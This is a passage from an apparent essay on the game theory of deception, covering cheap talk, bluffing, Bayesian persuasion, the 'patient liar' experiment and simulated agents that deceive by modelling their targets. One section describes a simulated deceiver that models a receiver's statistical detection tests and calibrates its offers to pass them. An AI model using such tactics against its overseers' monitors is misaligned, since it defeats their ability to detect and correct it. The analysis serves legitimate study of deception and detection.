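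A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below some cut-off c. After "low", the president's best choice is the midpoint of the range from 0 to c, which is c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2. When t is exactly c, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or she would use a different cut-off. Her ideal level, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the president's two choices:

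c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

The solution is c = 0.3. The president spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

Suppose t is 0.35. The adviser would like spending of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so she says "high". The president then spends 0.65, which is 0.3 too much. If she had said "low", he would have spent only 0.2 too little. Whenever t is between 0.3 and 0.4, her message leaves him worse off than "low" would have.

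He knows all this and still can't correct for it. When he hears "high", he can't tell 0.35 from 0.95, and his best guess is 0.65. If he decided to spend only 0.55 after "high", the adviser would start saying "high" whenever t was above 0.25.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model works like this: the adviser in effect reports only which interval t lies in. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) repairs mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.) In the example, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. There is room for two intervals when b is 0.1 and three when it is 0.05. Once b reaches 0.25, there is room for only one, so the adviser conveys nothing.

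The adviser doesn't have to lie to do any of this. "High" could mean "at least 0.3", which is true when t is 0.35. The words are also interchangeable, because her choice of word has no direct effect on her payoff. Sobel shows that an informative equilibrium of this game has one version in which the adviser always tells the truth, though not the whole truth, and another in which she always lies. The president spends the same amounts in both.

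It is less clear whether she deceives him when t is 0.35. By Sobel's main definition she doesn't, because "low" would have led the president to rule out the true level. Her message is then damaging but not deceptive. But the president only needs his estimate to be close, and "low" would have left it closer. For decisions like this, Sobel suggests that deception could instead mean leaving the target with beliefs further from the true state, and by that measure "high" is deceptive.

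The table compares the average losses when the president ignores the adviser, when she uses the two messages, and when he knows t.

| What the president learns | President's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact level | 0 | 0.010 |

The adviser would do best in the last row. Before she learns t, she would commit to complete honesty if she could, because the president's inaccurate guesses hurt her more than giving up the spending would. Once she knows t, she wants to exaggerate it. The president expects this, so both end up worse off. Sobel notes that this holds for a broad class of these games.

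*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that in this version of the model, a small chance of garbled messages can raise welfare for almost every level of bias. It also describes an earlier, simpler example by Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. To see why an unreliable channel might help, suppose strong job applicants send a pigeon and weak ones don't. If pigeons always arrived, an employer would reject anyone who hadn't sent one, so weak applicants would send them too, and the employer would learn nothing from them. If half the pigeons get lost, an applicant whose pigeon doesn't arrive may still be strong, so the employer might offer a junior job instead of a rejection. Weak applicants who would rather have the junior job than a senior one they can't handle then have no reason to send a pigeon.

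### How often to bluff

A bet in poker, unlike cheap talk, changes the stakes. Suppose the pot holds 2. The bettor is equally likely to have a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which. She can show her cards straight away or bet 2 first. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give her the pot, or call by adding 2 of his own, in which case the better hand takes everything.

If she bets only with winning hands, her opponent learns to fold whenever she bets. She then wins 2 with half her hands and nothing with the rest, an average of 1. The next table shows what happens if she also bets with some losing hands and he knows how many.

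| Losing hands she bets with | Share of her bets that are bluffs | His best reply | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Fold | 1 |
| A quarter | 20% | Fold | 1.25 |
| Half | 33% | Either | 1.5 |
| Three quarters | 43% | Call | 1.25 |
| All | 50% | Call | 1 |

Her average payoff is highest when she bluffs with half of her losing hands, which makes a third of her bets bluffs. If he calls, he wins 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, so he breaks even on average. In equilibrium he calls half of her bets. A bluff is then equally likely to win her 2 or lose her 2, so she also breaks even on bluffs.

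Her bluffs therefore earn nothing by themselves. But he calls only because she might be bluffing, and his calls raise her average earnings on winning hands from 2 to 3, since those hands earn 4 when he calls and 2 when he folds.

All of this stays within the limit on beliefs. When she bluffs, the probability he gives to a losing hand falls from 1/2 to 1/3. When she shows a losing hand without betting, it rises to 1. On average, when she has a losing hand, he gives that a probability of 2/3, up from the 1/2 he started with. She wins an extra 0.5 per hand from him even though his beliefs become more accurate on average.

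Sobel finds that bluffing is normal in zero-sum games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Apart from unusual cases, an informed player who randomises in equilibrium is bluffing. If neither player randomises, there are no bluffs. In his military example, taken from Hendricks and McAfee, an attacker knows which of two fronts matters more. The attacker wants to put resources there while the defender guards the other front, but the defender gets a noisy signal of where those resources went. The attacker randomises, and the defender sometimes makes the wrong choice despite knowing the attacker's strategy.

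### A prosecutor who commits in advance

The poker player decides whether to bluff after seeing her cards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what a sender could achieve by deciding beforehand what the target will find out. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt. Out of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty.

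Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor always establishes the truth, she convicts 30. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant along with three out of every seven innocent ones. It clears 40 innocent people completely and incriminates 60 people, half of whom are guilty. The judge knows how the investigation works and why he chose it. She is exactly 50% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty, and she convicts all 60. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but he could avoid the tie by incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people.)

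The prosecutor could not get more than 60 convictions by any method. The judge's rule requires that at least half of the people she convicts be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender who can commit does at least as well as he would in any other kind of communication with the same receiver.

The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once she is 50% sure of guilt. She would already acquit at 30%, so proving 40 defendants innocent loses him no convictions, while raising her belief in a defendant's guilt from 30% to 50% wins him one. If she instead set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever he investigated. If she began 60% sure that each defendant was guilty, he would do best to investigate nothing, because she would already convict everyone.

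The result depends on commitment. Suppose the prosecutor privately knew who was guilty and could say anything he liked. He would call every defendant guilty, the judge would ignore him, and he would get no convictions. His rule works only because he has to admit it when the evidence clears someone. The judge is persuaded in the other 60 cases because the prosecutor makes this admission in 40, and without a binding rule he would have no reason to make it in any of them.

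A weaker commitment also works. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can withhold results but can't forge them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran. She can then treat missing results as bad news for his case. Presumably the outcome would change if he could run several investigations in secret and show her only the most favorable one.

Some institutions come close to this kind of commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A school can adopt coarse grades that hide differences between its students. But prosecutors rarely control everything the court learns. An unexpected witness could spoil a prosecutor's plan, and the *Brady* rule would require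 the prosecutor to disclose what the witness said if it helped the accused.

The prosecutor never lies, and he doesn't know who is guilty when he designs the investigation. But he chooses an investigation that he expects to leave the judge with less accurate beliefs than a conclusive one would, which is deception in the broad sense.

### When equilibrium rules deception out

The poker bluff shows that deception, as Sobel defines it, can occur in equilibrium. The opponent is right about the bluffer's strategy but wrong about this hand, and she could have corrected him by showing her cards. Sobel also identifies conditions under which deception cannot occur or does no harm.

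A sender can't deceive a target who ignores its messages. This happens in the "babbling" equilibrium that every cheap-talk game has, where the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts, so the target gains nothing by heeding them, and the sender gains nothing by changing them because the target ignores them. Babbling is possible even between people who want exactly the same thing, so an absence of deception doesn't mean that they are communicating well.

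There is also no deception if every type sends a different message, because the target then learns the truth. This can happen even if the sender has no goodwill. Suppose that used cars are equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 thousand, and that every seller has a certificate showing the true value, which they can hide but not forge. If buyers paid the average of 3 for a car without a certificate, owners of cars worth 4 or 5 would show theirs. The remaining cars would be worth 2 on average, so owners of cars worth 3 would show theirs too, and then owners of cars worth 2. Only cars worth 1 would be left, so buyers could infer the value of any car sold without a certificate. Sobel's survey credits this argument to Grossman and Milgrom.

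The argument fails if buyers can't be sure that a seller has a certificate. Suppose that half of the sellers at each car value have none. Sellers with certificates for 1 or 2 can then pass for sellers without one, and the average car without a visible certificate is worth about 2.57. Sellers with certificates for 3 or more still show them. Hiding a certificate for 1 is deceptive by Sobel's definition, since showing it would have revealed the truth, and it gains the seller about 1.57. Buyers pay the right price on average, but the sellers who really have no certificate lose money, because they get 2.57 for cars worth 3 on average.

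Deception does no damage in equilibrium if the sender and the target have the same payoffs. The sender picks the message that leads to the best result for herself, given how the target will respond. Because their payoffs are the same, no other message would have led to a better result for the target. She may still leave the target with a less accurate belief than another message would have, but only when the difference doesn't affect the payoff. The argument assumes that a message affects payoffs only through the target's response. If the clearest message took more effort to send, a sender who cared about the effort would no longer have quite the same payoffs as the target.

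### Why the target still listens

The president knows that the adviser will sometimes mislead him. When t is between 0.3 and about 0.58, which is more than a quarter of all cases, he would do better to ignore her and spend 0.5 than to act on "high" and spend 0.65. But he can't tell which cases these are, and if he ignored her every time, his average loss would rise from 0.031 to 0.083. Sobel also concludes that in such games generally, the target prefers an equilibrium with some damaging messages to one with no information.

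Paying attention to the deceiver may not raise a well-informed target's average payoff, but it cannot lower that payoff as long as the deceiver's behaviour stays the same. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 whether she acquits everyone or follows the prosecutor's evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. Similarly, the human in the shutdown game gains nothing by watching what the AI does if every AI helps.

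The poker player's opponent is worse off than either of them. He would average 1 per hand if betting were banned, but he averages 0.5 when she can bet. He can't recover the difference by deciding in advance to ignore her bets. If he always called, she would stop bluffing, and if he always folded, she would bet every time. Either way, she would average 2 and he would average 0.

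## When the target's model of the deceiver is wrong

A target who knows how each type of deceiver behaves cannot be led away from the truth on average, but a house seller who is wrong about buyers can be. Suppose the seller still thinks that 90% of keen buyers ask for a second viewing, but keen buyers have learned to stay away and only 10% now ask. On average, the seller then gives a keen buyer a 0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × 9%, or about 14.5%, chance of being keen, far below the initial 40%. Over all buyers, keen and lukewarm, the average is about 21%. At 172 per percentage point, the seller loses about 3,200 per sale. Buyers as a group now gain at the seller's expense, whereas keen buyers gained only at the expense of lukewarm ones when the seller's model was right.

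The seller's model is misspecified, meaning it leaves out what the other agent actually does or gives it the wrong probability. A target can have such a model because it cannot represent a deceiver who reasons one step further than the target does, or because it knows only how deceivers behave on average.

### A generous first offer

In the ultimatum game, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Alon and colleagues simulate two agents playing this game for twelve rounds.

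The receiver is at level 0, so it expects one of three types of sender, none of which models anyone else. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often. The other two types value only what they keep above a threshold, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They usually open low. They offer more after a refusal, but never more than an offer the receiver has already accepted.

The receiver's best strategy depends on which type of sender it faces. Suppose that a sender with the 0.1 threshold always makes the lowest offer it still considers. If the receiver accepts the first offer of 0.1, it will get 0.1 in every round, or 1.2 in total. If it refuses five times, the offer rises to 0.6, and by accepting that for the remaining seven rounds the receiver gets 4.2 and leaves the sender 2.8. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer, so the receiver gains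 nothing by refusing and should accept whatever it is offered.

A level 1 sender can work all this out. It wants the receiver to accept low offers, which the receiver will do only if it thinks the sender is random. So the sender opens with a generous offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then lowers its offers.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. The receiver initially gives each type a probability of one third, and accepts every offer. Threshold senders open with 0.7 one time in a thousand, and when they do, they follow it with 0.1 six times in ten.

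| Round | Offer | Probability from a random sender | Probability from a threshold sender | Belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1/11 | 0.001 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1/11 | 0.6 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1/11 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 12 | 0.1 | 1/11 each time | Already ruled out | 100% |

A random sender makes these twelve offers with probability (1/11)¹², the same as any other twelve, so no sequence can rule out the random type. The receiver's belief in that type falls only when another type is more likely to make the offer, as in round 2. A second offer of 0.1 in round 3 would have lowered that belief to about 38%, because a threshold sender always repeats an offer of 0.1 that has just been accepted.

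The sender avoids this by offering 0.2 instead. A threshold sender never goes above an offer that the receiver has accepted, so the receiver now assigns both threshold types zero probability. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so after giving up an extra 0.1, the sender can offer as little as it likes. It keeps 10.1 of the 12 units, about 68% more than the 6 that a random sender would keep on average.

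In the simulations, the level 1 sender also opened fairly high and then cut its offers sharply, and the receiver believed the sender was random throughout all twelve rounds. On average, a sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more.

The receiver's only error is to leave out the sender it is actually facing. It calculates correctly and has the right model of every level −1 sender, and Alon and colleagues assume that it would identify any of them correctly. The random type makes deception easy, but Alon and colleagues point out that the sender doesn't strictly need it. A deceiver can gain whenever it can pass for a type that the target would treat better than the deceiver's own. They found the same pattern in a zero-sum game.

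### Targets who know only the average

A person might also misjudge someone despite knowing everything he could learn from the available statistics. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) gives the example of someone who judges people's honesty by whether they look him in the eye.

Suppose that half of all people are manipulative. In most meetings nothing is at stake, and only the honest half make eye contact. In one meeting out of five, somebody wants something, such as a loan, and everyone makes eye contact. A lender who lumps all meetings together will correctly find that honest people always make eye contact and that manipulative people do so 20% of the time. When a borrower makes eye contact, the lender applies Bayes' rule and concludes that the borrower is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. The right answer is 50%, because every borrower makes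 eye contact.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain behaviour by the person's character and pay too little attention to the situation. Ettinger and Jehiel cite a 1977 experiment in which some people wrote difficult quiz questions and others tried to answer them. The answerers thought they were less able than the questioners, although the questioners had chosen subjects they themselves knew about.

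In Ettinger and Jehiel's theory, a player sorts situations into groups, called analogy classes, and learns only how others behave on average within each group. The player assumes others behave that way in every situation in the group and chooses the best reply. In equilibrium, these averages must match how others actually behave. Ordinary equilibrium is the special case in which each situation is in its own group.

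The lender's averages pass this test. Manipulative people do make eye contact in 20% of meetings, and they keep doing so because he keeps trusting them. Jehiel argues in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that people in complex environments often have to rely on such averages, because nobody can collect enough evidence about every situation separately. Common situations count for more in an average than rare ones, so the lender judges borrowers mainly by what people do when they aren't borrowing.

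Ettinger and Jehiel show that a deceiver can profit from this even in a zero-sum game, where a fully informed target can always limit its losses. Two players meet twice. Each time, the target pays the deceiver one of these amounts:

| Deceiver's move | Target plays Left | Target plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 3 |
| Down | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

If both players were fully rational, the target would lose an average of 35/9 per meeting, or about 7.8 over the two meetings. Suppose only half of the people in the deceiver's role are sophisticated. The others always play Up, which is their best move against the target's average behaviour. Sophisticated deceivers play Up first and then Down. The target knows that one type always plays Up and that the other plays Up half the time, but doesn't know the order of the second type's moves.

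When the target sees Up in the first meeting, it reasons that the simple type was certain to play Up and the sophisticated type had an even chance of doing so. Its belief that it faces the simple type rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so it expects Up again with probability 5/6. If that probability were correct, the target would lose 3.7 on average by playing Right and 4.2 by playing Left, so it plays Right. The sophisticated deceiver plays Down and gets 7.

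The deceiver gets 12 in total. It could have earned 5.5 in the first meeting by playing Bottom, so it gave up 0.5 to set up the second. The target loses 10 on average over both types, but could have limited its losses to 7.8. A target who knew that everyone begins with Up would have learned nothing from seeing it. That target would have played Left in the second meeting, and the sophisticated deceiver would have earned nothing there by playing Down.

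### The patient liar

In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2020; published in *Experimental Economics*, 2021), Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory on 417 people, mostly students in Paris. Each receiver played twenty periods with the same sender. In each period, the computer picked 0 or 1 at random and showed it to the sender, who told the receiver, truthfully or not, which number it was. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1, earned more the closer it was to the computer's number, and afterwards saw whether the message had been true.

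Human senders earned the square of the receiver's error, so they wanted that error to be as large as possible. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. Period 5 counted five times as much as any of the other nineteen periods. In the baseline version, each human sender had to send about ten false messages but could choose when. Receivers knew the share of truthful computers and knew that human senders lied half of the time on average, but they did not know that human senders gained from their errors.

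A receiver who reasons coarsely takes "half of the time" to mean that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every period. Every true message then doubles the odds that the receiver assigns to the sender being a computer.

| True messages so far | Belief that the sender is a computer | Expected chance that the next message is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
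| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |

(The published paper prints 5/26 for the fourth figure in the last column, but its own formula gives 1/6.)

The receiver's best guess differs from the message by the probability that the message is false. In period 1 he picks a number 0.4 away from the message, so a true message earns the sender 0.4² = 0.16 and a false one earns her 0.6² = 0.36. Once he catches her in a lie, he knows she is human and picks 0.5 every time, which earns her 0.25 whatever she says.

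A patient liar tells the truth four times and lies in period 5. A sender who lies at once earns more at first but has no credibility left when it matters. Over the first five periods, with a coarse receiver, they earn

patient: 0.4² + (1/3)² + (1/4)² + (1/6)² + 5 × 0.9² ≈ 4.41

at once: 0.6² + 3 × 0.5² + 5 × 0.5² = 2.36

By being patient, the sender loses 0.75 over the first four periods and gains 2.80 in the fifth. The last fifteen periods don't affect the comparison, because by then both senders have revealed themselves.

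If receivers understood this, widespread use of the tactic would make it unprofitable. Suppose every human sender were a patient liar and every receiver knew it. Receivers would trust the first four messages completely and expect a lie in period 5 with probability 0.8. A patient liar would then earn only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, less than the 3 she could get by lying straight away. In the standard equilibrium, human senders therefore use the tactic only about 14% of the time, and it earns them no more than lying earlier.

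In the baseline version, human senders used the tactic 28% of the time. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), an earlier draft with the same title, reports 27%, based on 300 plays of the game instead of 500. The abstract of Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) gives roughly 25% across several versions. Over the first five periods, senders who waited to lie earned 3.61 on average, while those who lied earlier earned 2.92.

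Four fifths of senders were human, and 28% of those were patient liars, so a receiver had a 22% chance of meeting a patient liar and a 20% chance of meeting a computer. Receivers therefore had good reason to become much more suspicious in period 5. But on average, those who had heard four true messages were about as trusting in period 5 as in period 4.

Ettinger and Jehiel divided these receivers by how they behaved as the true messages accumulated. About 57% never became more suspicious, as the coarse theory predicts, and 24% grew more trusting until period 5 and then became less trusting. The first group earned 6.15 over the five periods, and the second earned 6.95. A receiver who ignored every message and always picked 0.5 was guaranteed 6.75. The first group therefore did worse than if it had ignored the messages, which cannot happen on average to a target whose model of the sender is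 right.

The estimate that three quarters of people reason coarsely comes from the senders. In the theory, a coarse sender doesn't see that her messages affect what the receiver will believe later, so she chooses between truth and lie at random each time. By chance, one coarse sender in 32 will tell the truth four times and then lie. If every sophisticated sender uses this tactic on purpose, their share β satisfies β + (1 − β)/32 = 0.28, which gives about one quarter. The 24% of receivers who drew back in period 5 fit the same estimate. According to the 2016 draft, the tactic remains the best one for a sophisticated sender until the share of sophisticated players passes 57%.

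Ettinger and Jehiel also changed the game in several ways. The coarse theory predicts that about 27% of human senders will use the tactic in every version below, whereas the standard equilibrium predicts different rates.

| Version | Senders who used the tactic | Standard equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% | 14% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 25% | 7.5% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
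| Receivers know that senders profit from their errors | 19% | 14% |
| Play stops after period 5 | 5% | 14% |

The coarse theory fits the second row better. In the third row, the rate is close to the standard theory's prediction, but it fell from the baseline, whereas the standard theory predicts a rise.

Neither theory explains the last row. When play ended with period 5, senders behaved as if they were tossing a coin each time, which would produce the tactic about 3% of the time. The short version also had no requirement to send about ten false messages, but that cannot account for the difference, because the 2016 draft reports that 28% of senders used the tactic in a twenty-period version without the requirement. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may reason differently about a simpler game, or expect others to be more alert when the important period is also the last. Either way,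 the estimate of three quarters describes how people played a particular kind of long game, and it would be risky to assume it holds in other situations.

### Lying to a less strategic enemy

Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, asks how such a lie can work on an enemy who knows the liar is his enemy. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, gives simplified payoffs in which the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain, and exaggerates the difference between Calais and Normandy to make the logic clearer.

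| Allies | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies gain 0.2 on average. The fake army makes no difference. If it gave the Germans useful information, they would use it against the Allies, who would do better to send none.

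Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, points out that this doesn't explain why the Germans took seriously a signal that their enemy could easily fake. It also doesn't explain why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to take it seriously, didn't pretend to aim at Normandy and attack Calais, which was worth twice as much.

In Crawford's 2003 model, some players may be less strategic than others, and the rational players know this. In some important cases, the rational players exploit the less strategic ones without being fooled themselves. According to Ettinger and Jehiel, this exploitation requires enough players of limited rationality, and if there are too few, everyone gets only the equilibrium payoff.

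A deceiver might settle for a smaller gain if some of its targets ignore the deception. Suppose that some Germans believe whatever the fake army suggests, and the rest defend Calais regardless, because it is the more obvious target. If the Allies pretend to aim at Calais and attack Normandy, both groups are in the wrong place and the Allies are sure to gain 1. If they pretend to aim at Normandy and attack Calais, they gain 2 against the believers and lose 1 against the rest. The second plan is better only if more than two thirds of the Germans are believers. With fewer believers, the Allies should pretend to aim at Calais, because that plan also works against Germans who ignore the fake army.

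A deceiver can also exploit a target who is too suspicious. In a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the defeated general Cao Cao has to choose between an easy road and a terrible one. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the terrible road and waits there. The fires accurately signal where Kongming is, but Cao Cao expects deception. He assumes they are a trick to drive him onto the easy road, takes the terrible one, and walks into the ambush.

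According to Ettinger and Jehiel, the players in Crawford's model who draw inferences are fully rational, and those who get fooled follow fixed rules. In Ettinger and Jehiel's own model, the targets reason about what they see and update by Bayes' rule, but they end up worse off because they rely on averages that leave out timing. This makes their theory more useful for explaining how a deceiver can fool a careful target.

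### What a further level is worth

Reasoning at a higher level helps only when the other agent reasons at the level one expects. Cao Cao, for example, would have escaped if he had thought one step less. The gain from each additional level can also shrink quickly. The house sale shows both effects.

A keen level 1 buyer facing a level 0 seller is 8,000 better off if she skips the second viewing. A level 2 seller infers nothing from whether the buyer asks for one. A level 3 buyer realises this, so she stops pretending not to be keen and goes to the viewing. Her only gain over a level 1 buyer facing the same level 2 seller is the inspection, worth 2,000.

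Visiting is also a risk, because if the seller is at level 0, she ends up 8,000 worse off than if she had stayed away. She should therefore go only if she is at least 80% sure that the seller is at level 2. Camerer and colleagues estimated from other games that people average about a step and a half of reasoning, so she would seldom have good reason to be that sure.

The gains from deception shrank in the fruit shop too, but both examples are too simple to prove that returns always diminish.

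Extra sophistication was also of limited value to targets in the Paris experiment. A receiver who ignored the sender and always picked 0.5 would have needed no theory of when she would lie, and would have earned 0.60 more over five periods than one who trusted her. Receivers who stopped trusting her at the right moment earned only another 0.20.

### Whether repeated play corrects the target

One objection is that targets learn. A target who keeps losing money should eventually question his model of the deceiver, and the deceiver's advantage should disappear.

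The Paris experiment partly supports the objection. Each receiver played the whole game five times, with a new sender each time. In the version where receivers knew that human senders profited from their errors, patient liars earned 3.75 and 3.86 in the first two games, compared with 2.98 and 2.57 for senders who lied earlier. From the third game on, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly, as standard equilibrium predicts. Receivers who knew what the senders wanted could understand why they had been deceived and prepare for it.

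In the baseline version, receivers didn't have that information, and the overall share of trusting receivers was the same in the last game as in the first two, at 56%. But this average hides a difference between people who had met a patient liar and people who hadn't:

| Receivers in the last two baseline games | Still trusting in period 5 | Drew back in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Had met a patient liar before | 48% | 30% |
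| Had never met one | 74% | 3% |

The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that people learned from being deceived, not just from playing more. Almost none of those who had been lucky so far became cautious.

The target can learn this way only if he finds out about the lie. Receivers in Paris saw the truth after every period, but many real targets never do. In an experiment on lying and reputation in financial markets, Villeval and co-authors found that people replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. A target who sees only deniable lies may have little reason to change his mind about the deceiver, even after a long history together.

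More evidence also doesn't help if the target records it in the wrong form. The statement "Human senders lie half of the time" remained true however often receivers lost in period 5. Someone who records only the overall rate could watch a thousand games and still expect a lie to be equally likely in every period. To correct the mistake, he would have to record period 5 separately, and the overall rate would give him no reason to.

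The receiver in the ultimatum game is in a worse position because it assigns the level 1 sender zero probability. Bayes' rule can only move probability between types the receiver already considers possible, so even after a hundred more rounds it would consider only a random sender and two threshold senders. It could still notice that it keeps earning less than it expects, even if it couldn't work out why.

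Even when individual targets learn, deceivers can move on to new ones. Ettinger and Jehiel note that in real life inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones, and that newcomers often know the general statistics but have never been deceived. Repeated play therefore protects a seller who deals with the same buyers for years and finds out afterwards which of them were keen, but it does much less for a first-time house seller dealing with a buyer who has bought twenty.

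## Detection, retaliation and reputation as costs of deceiving

The house buyer has risked little so far. If the seller sees through her act, she pays the full price, as she would have anyway, and has only missed an inspection. But a seller who feels cheated might refuse to sell to her at all.

Suppose that deceiving someone gains G if they don't notice and loses L if they do, both compared with honesty, and that it costs c either way. If p is the probability that the target notices, deception pays when

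(1 − p)·G − p·L − c > 0, or equivalently p < (G − c) / (G + L)

For the buyer, G is 10,000 and c is 2,000. If a seller who catches her charges the full price, L is 0, and pretending pays as long as the seller's chance of catching her is below 80%. If the seller would instead refuse to sell, and the house is worth 6,000 more to her than the full price, the limit drops to 50%. If it is worth 30,000 more, the limit is 20%. But no penalty deters a buyer who is certain to get away with it, so the seller also needs some way of detecting the pretense.

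### Noticing without understanding

In the ultimatum game described earlier, a level 0 receiver never detected that a level 1 sender was exploiting it. It could only work out which of the senders it knew about was most likely, and that was always the random one. Alon and colleagues designed the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), which adds two tests to check whether any of those senders fits the observed behavior well enough.

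In the pattern test, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type of sender and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. A type fails if the real offers shrink much more, or much less, than its simulated offers. This test catches unusual repetition that Bayes' rule misses. A random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 nine times in a row as to make any other specific sequence of nine offers, but very few of its sequences are that repetitive.

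In the reward test, the receiver also simulates how much it should have earned by now from each type of sender. A type fails if the receiver's actual total is too far from the simulated totals for that type. In the earlier example, the sender offered 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and then 0.1 in every later round. After five rounds the receiver has 1.2, and fewer than 4% of random senders would have given it so little. After twelve rounds it has 1.9, whereas a random sender would have given it 6 on average.

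Each test is stricter at higher settings. At a setting of 0.1, a type fails if the real value is in the top or bottom tenth of the simulated values. If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy.

In the ultimatum game, the defensive policy, once triggered, is to refuse every later offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Economists call this a grim trigger. The receiver still doesn't know what the sender is doing, but the sender can simulate the receiver, so it can predict the refusals and has a reason to avoid provoking them. The threat is credible because the receiver carries it out automatically, without considering that accepting even 0.1 would be better than getting nothing.

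With the pattern test set at 0.1 and the reward test at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But a fairer ratio doesn't always mean that the receiver earns more. Against a sender with a threshold of 0.1, most settings raised the receiver's earnings above the 0.1 per round it would otherwise have got, and the best doubled them, but some cut them by more than half. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from offers above 0.5, so it would lose too much by looking random for long. Under nearly all settings it set off the refusals early, which left the receiver with less than 0.1 per round and the sender with much less than before.

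### Staying just inside the limits

A deceiver that can simulate its target can also simulate the target's tests, and Alon and colleagues assume that it does. The deceiver can then take as much as possible without failing them.

When the receiver accepts everything, one random sender in ten gives away less than about 4.6 over twelve rounds. With the reward test alone, set at 0.1, a deceiver can therefore pass by giving away just over that amount and keep about 7.4, which is 2.7 less than the 10.1 it kept without the test. Deception still earns it far more than being recognised as a sender with a threshold of 0.1, because the receiver could then have bargained it down to 2.8. Raising the test's setting to 0.3 only lowers the deceiver's share to about 6.6.

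The simulated senders kept pretending to be random, but they varied their offers to pass the pattern test and gave away enough to pass the reward test. The sender with the lower threshold did this until the tests required offers that were no longer worth making, and then let the receiver end the game. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The sender responded to the tests by improving its disguise instead of revealing its type. The better disguise cost it more, because a sender can only pass for a generous one by giving money away.

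A longer game protects the receiver better because luck averages out over more rounds. At a setting of 0.1, a deceiver can underpay by about 0.12 per round over twelve rounds, but by only about 0.04 per round over a hundred. But the threat of refusal weakens as the game goes on, because the sender has less future income left to lose.

These limits hold only if the target knows what normal behaviour looks like. Alon and colleagues concede that some deceivers may imitate it too well to be caught, and that erratic behaviour makes deceivers harder to detect. They also describe work by Piazza and co-authors (2023) on agents that communicate and use theory of mind to defend themselves. Deceivers in that work thrived when they could exploit targets that kept playing the same way, learned in biased ways or behaved irrationally. Those targets could at least reason about the deceiver's intentions,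 which a level 0 receiver facing a level 1 sender cannot do.

### A defence that costs nothing

Refusing all offers hurts the receiver too. In a zero-sum game, the target has a better option, which is to choose the move with the best worst case, known as minimax. Alon and colleagues test it in a game where chance picks one of two payoff tables. An informed player may know which table it is, and the opponent never does. The opponent pays the informed player these amounts in each of twelve rounds:

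| Table in use | Informed player's move | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Middle | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

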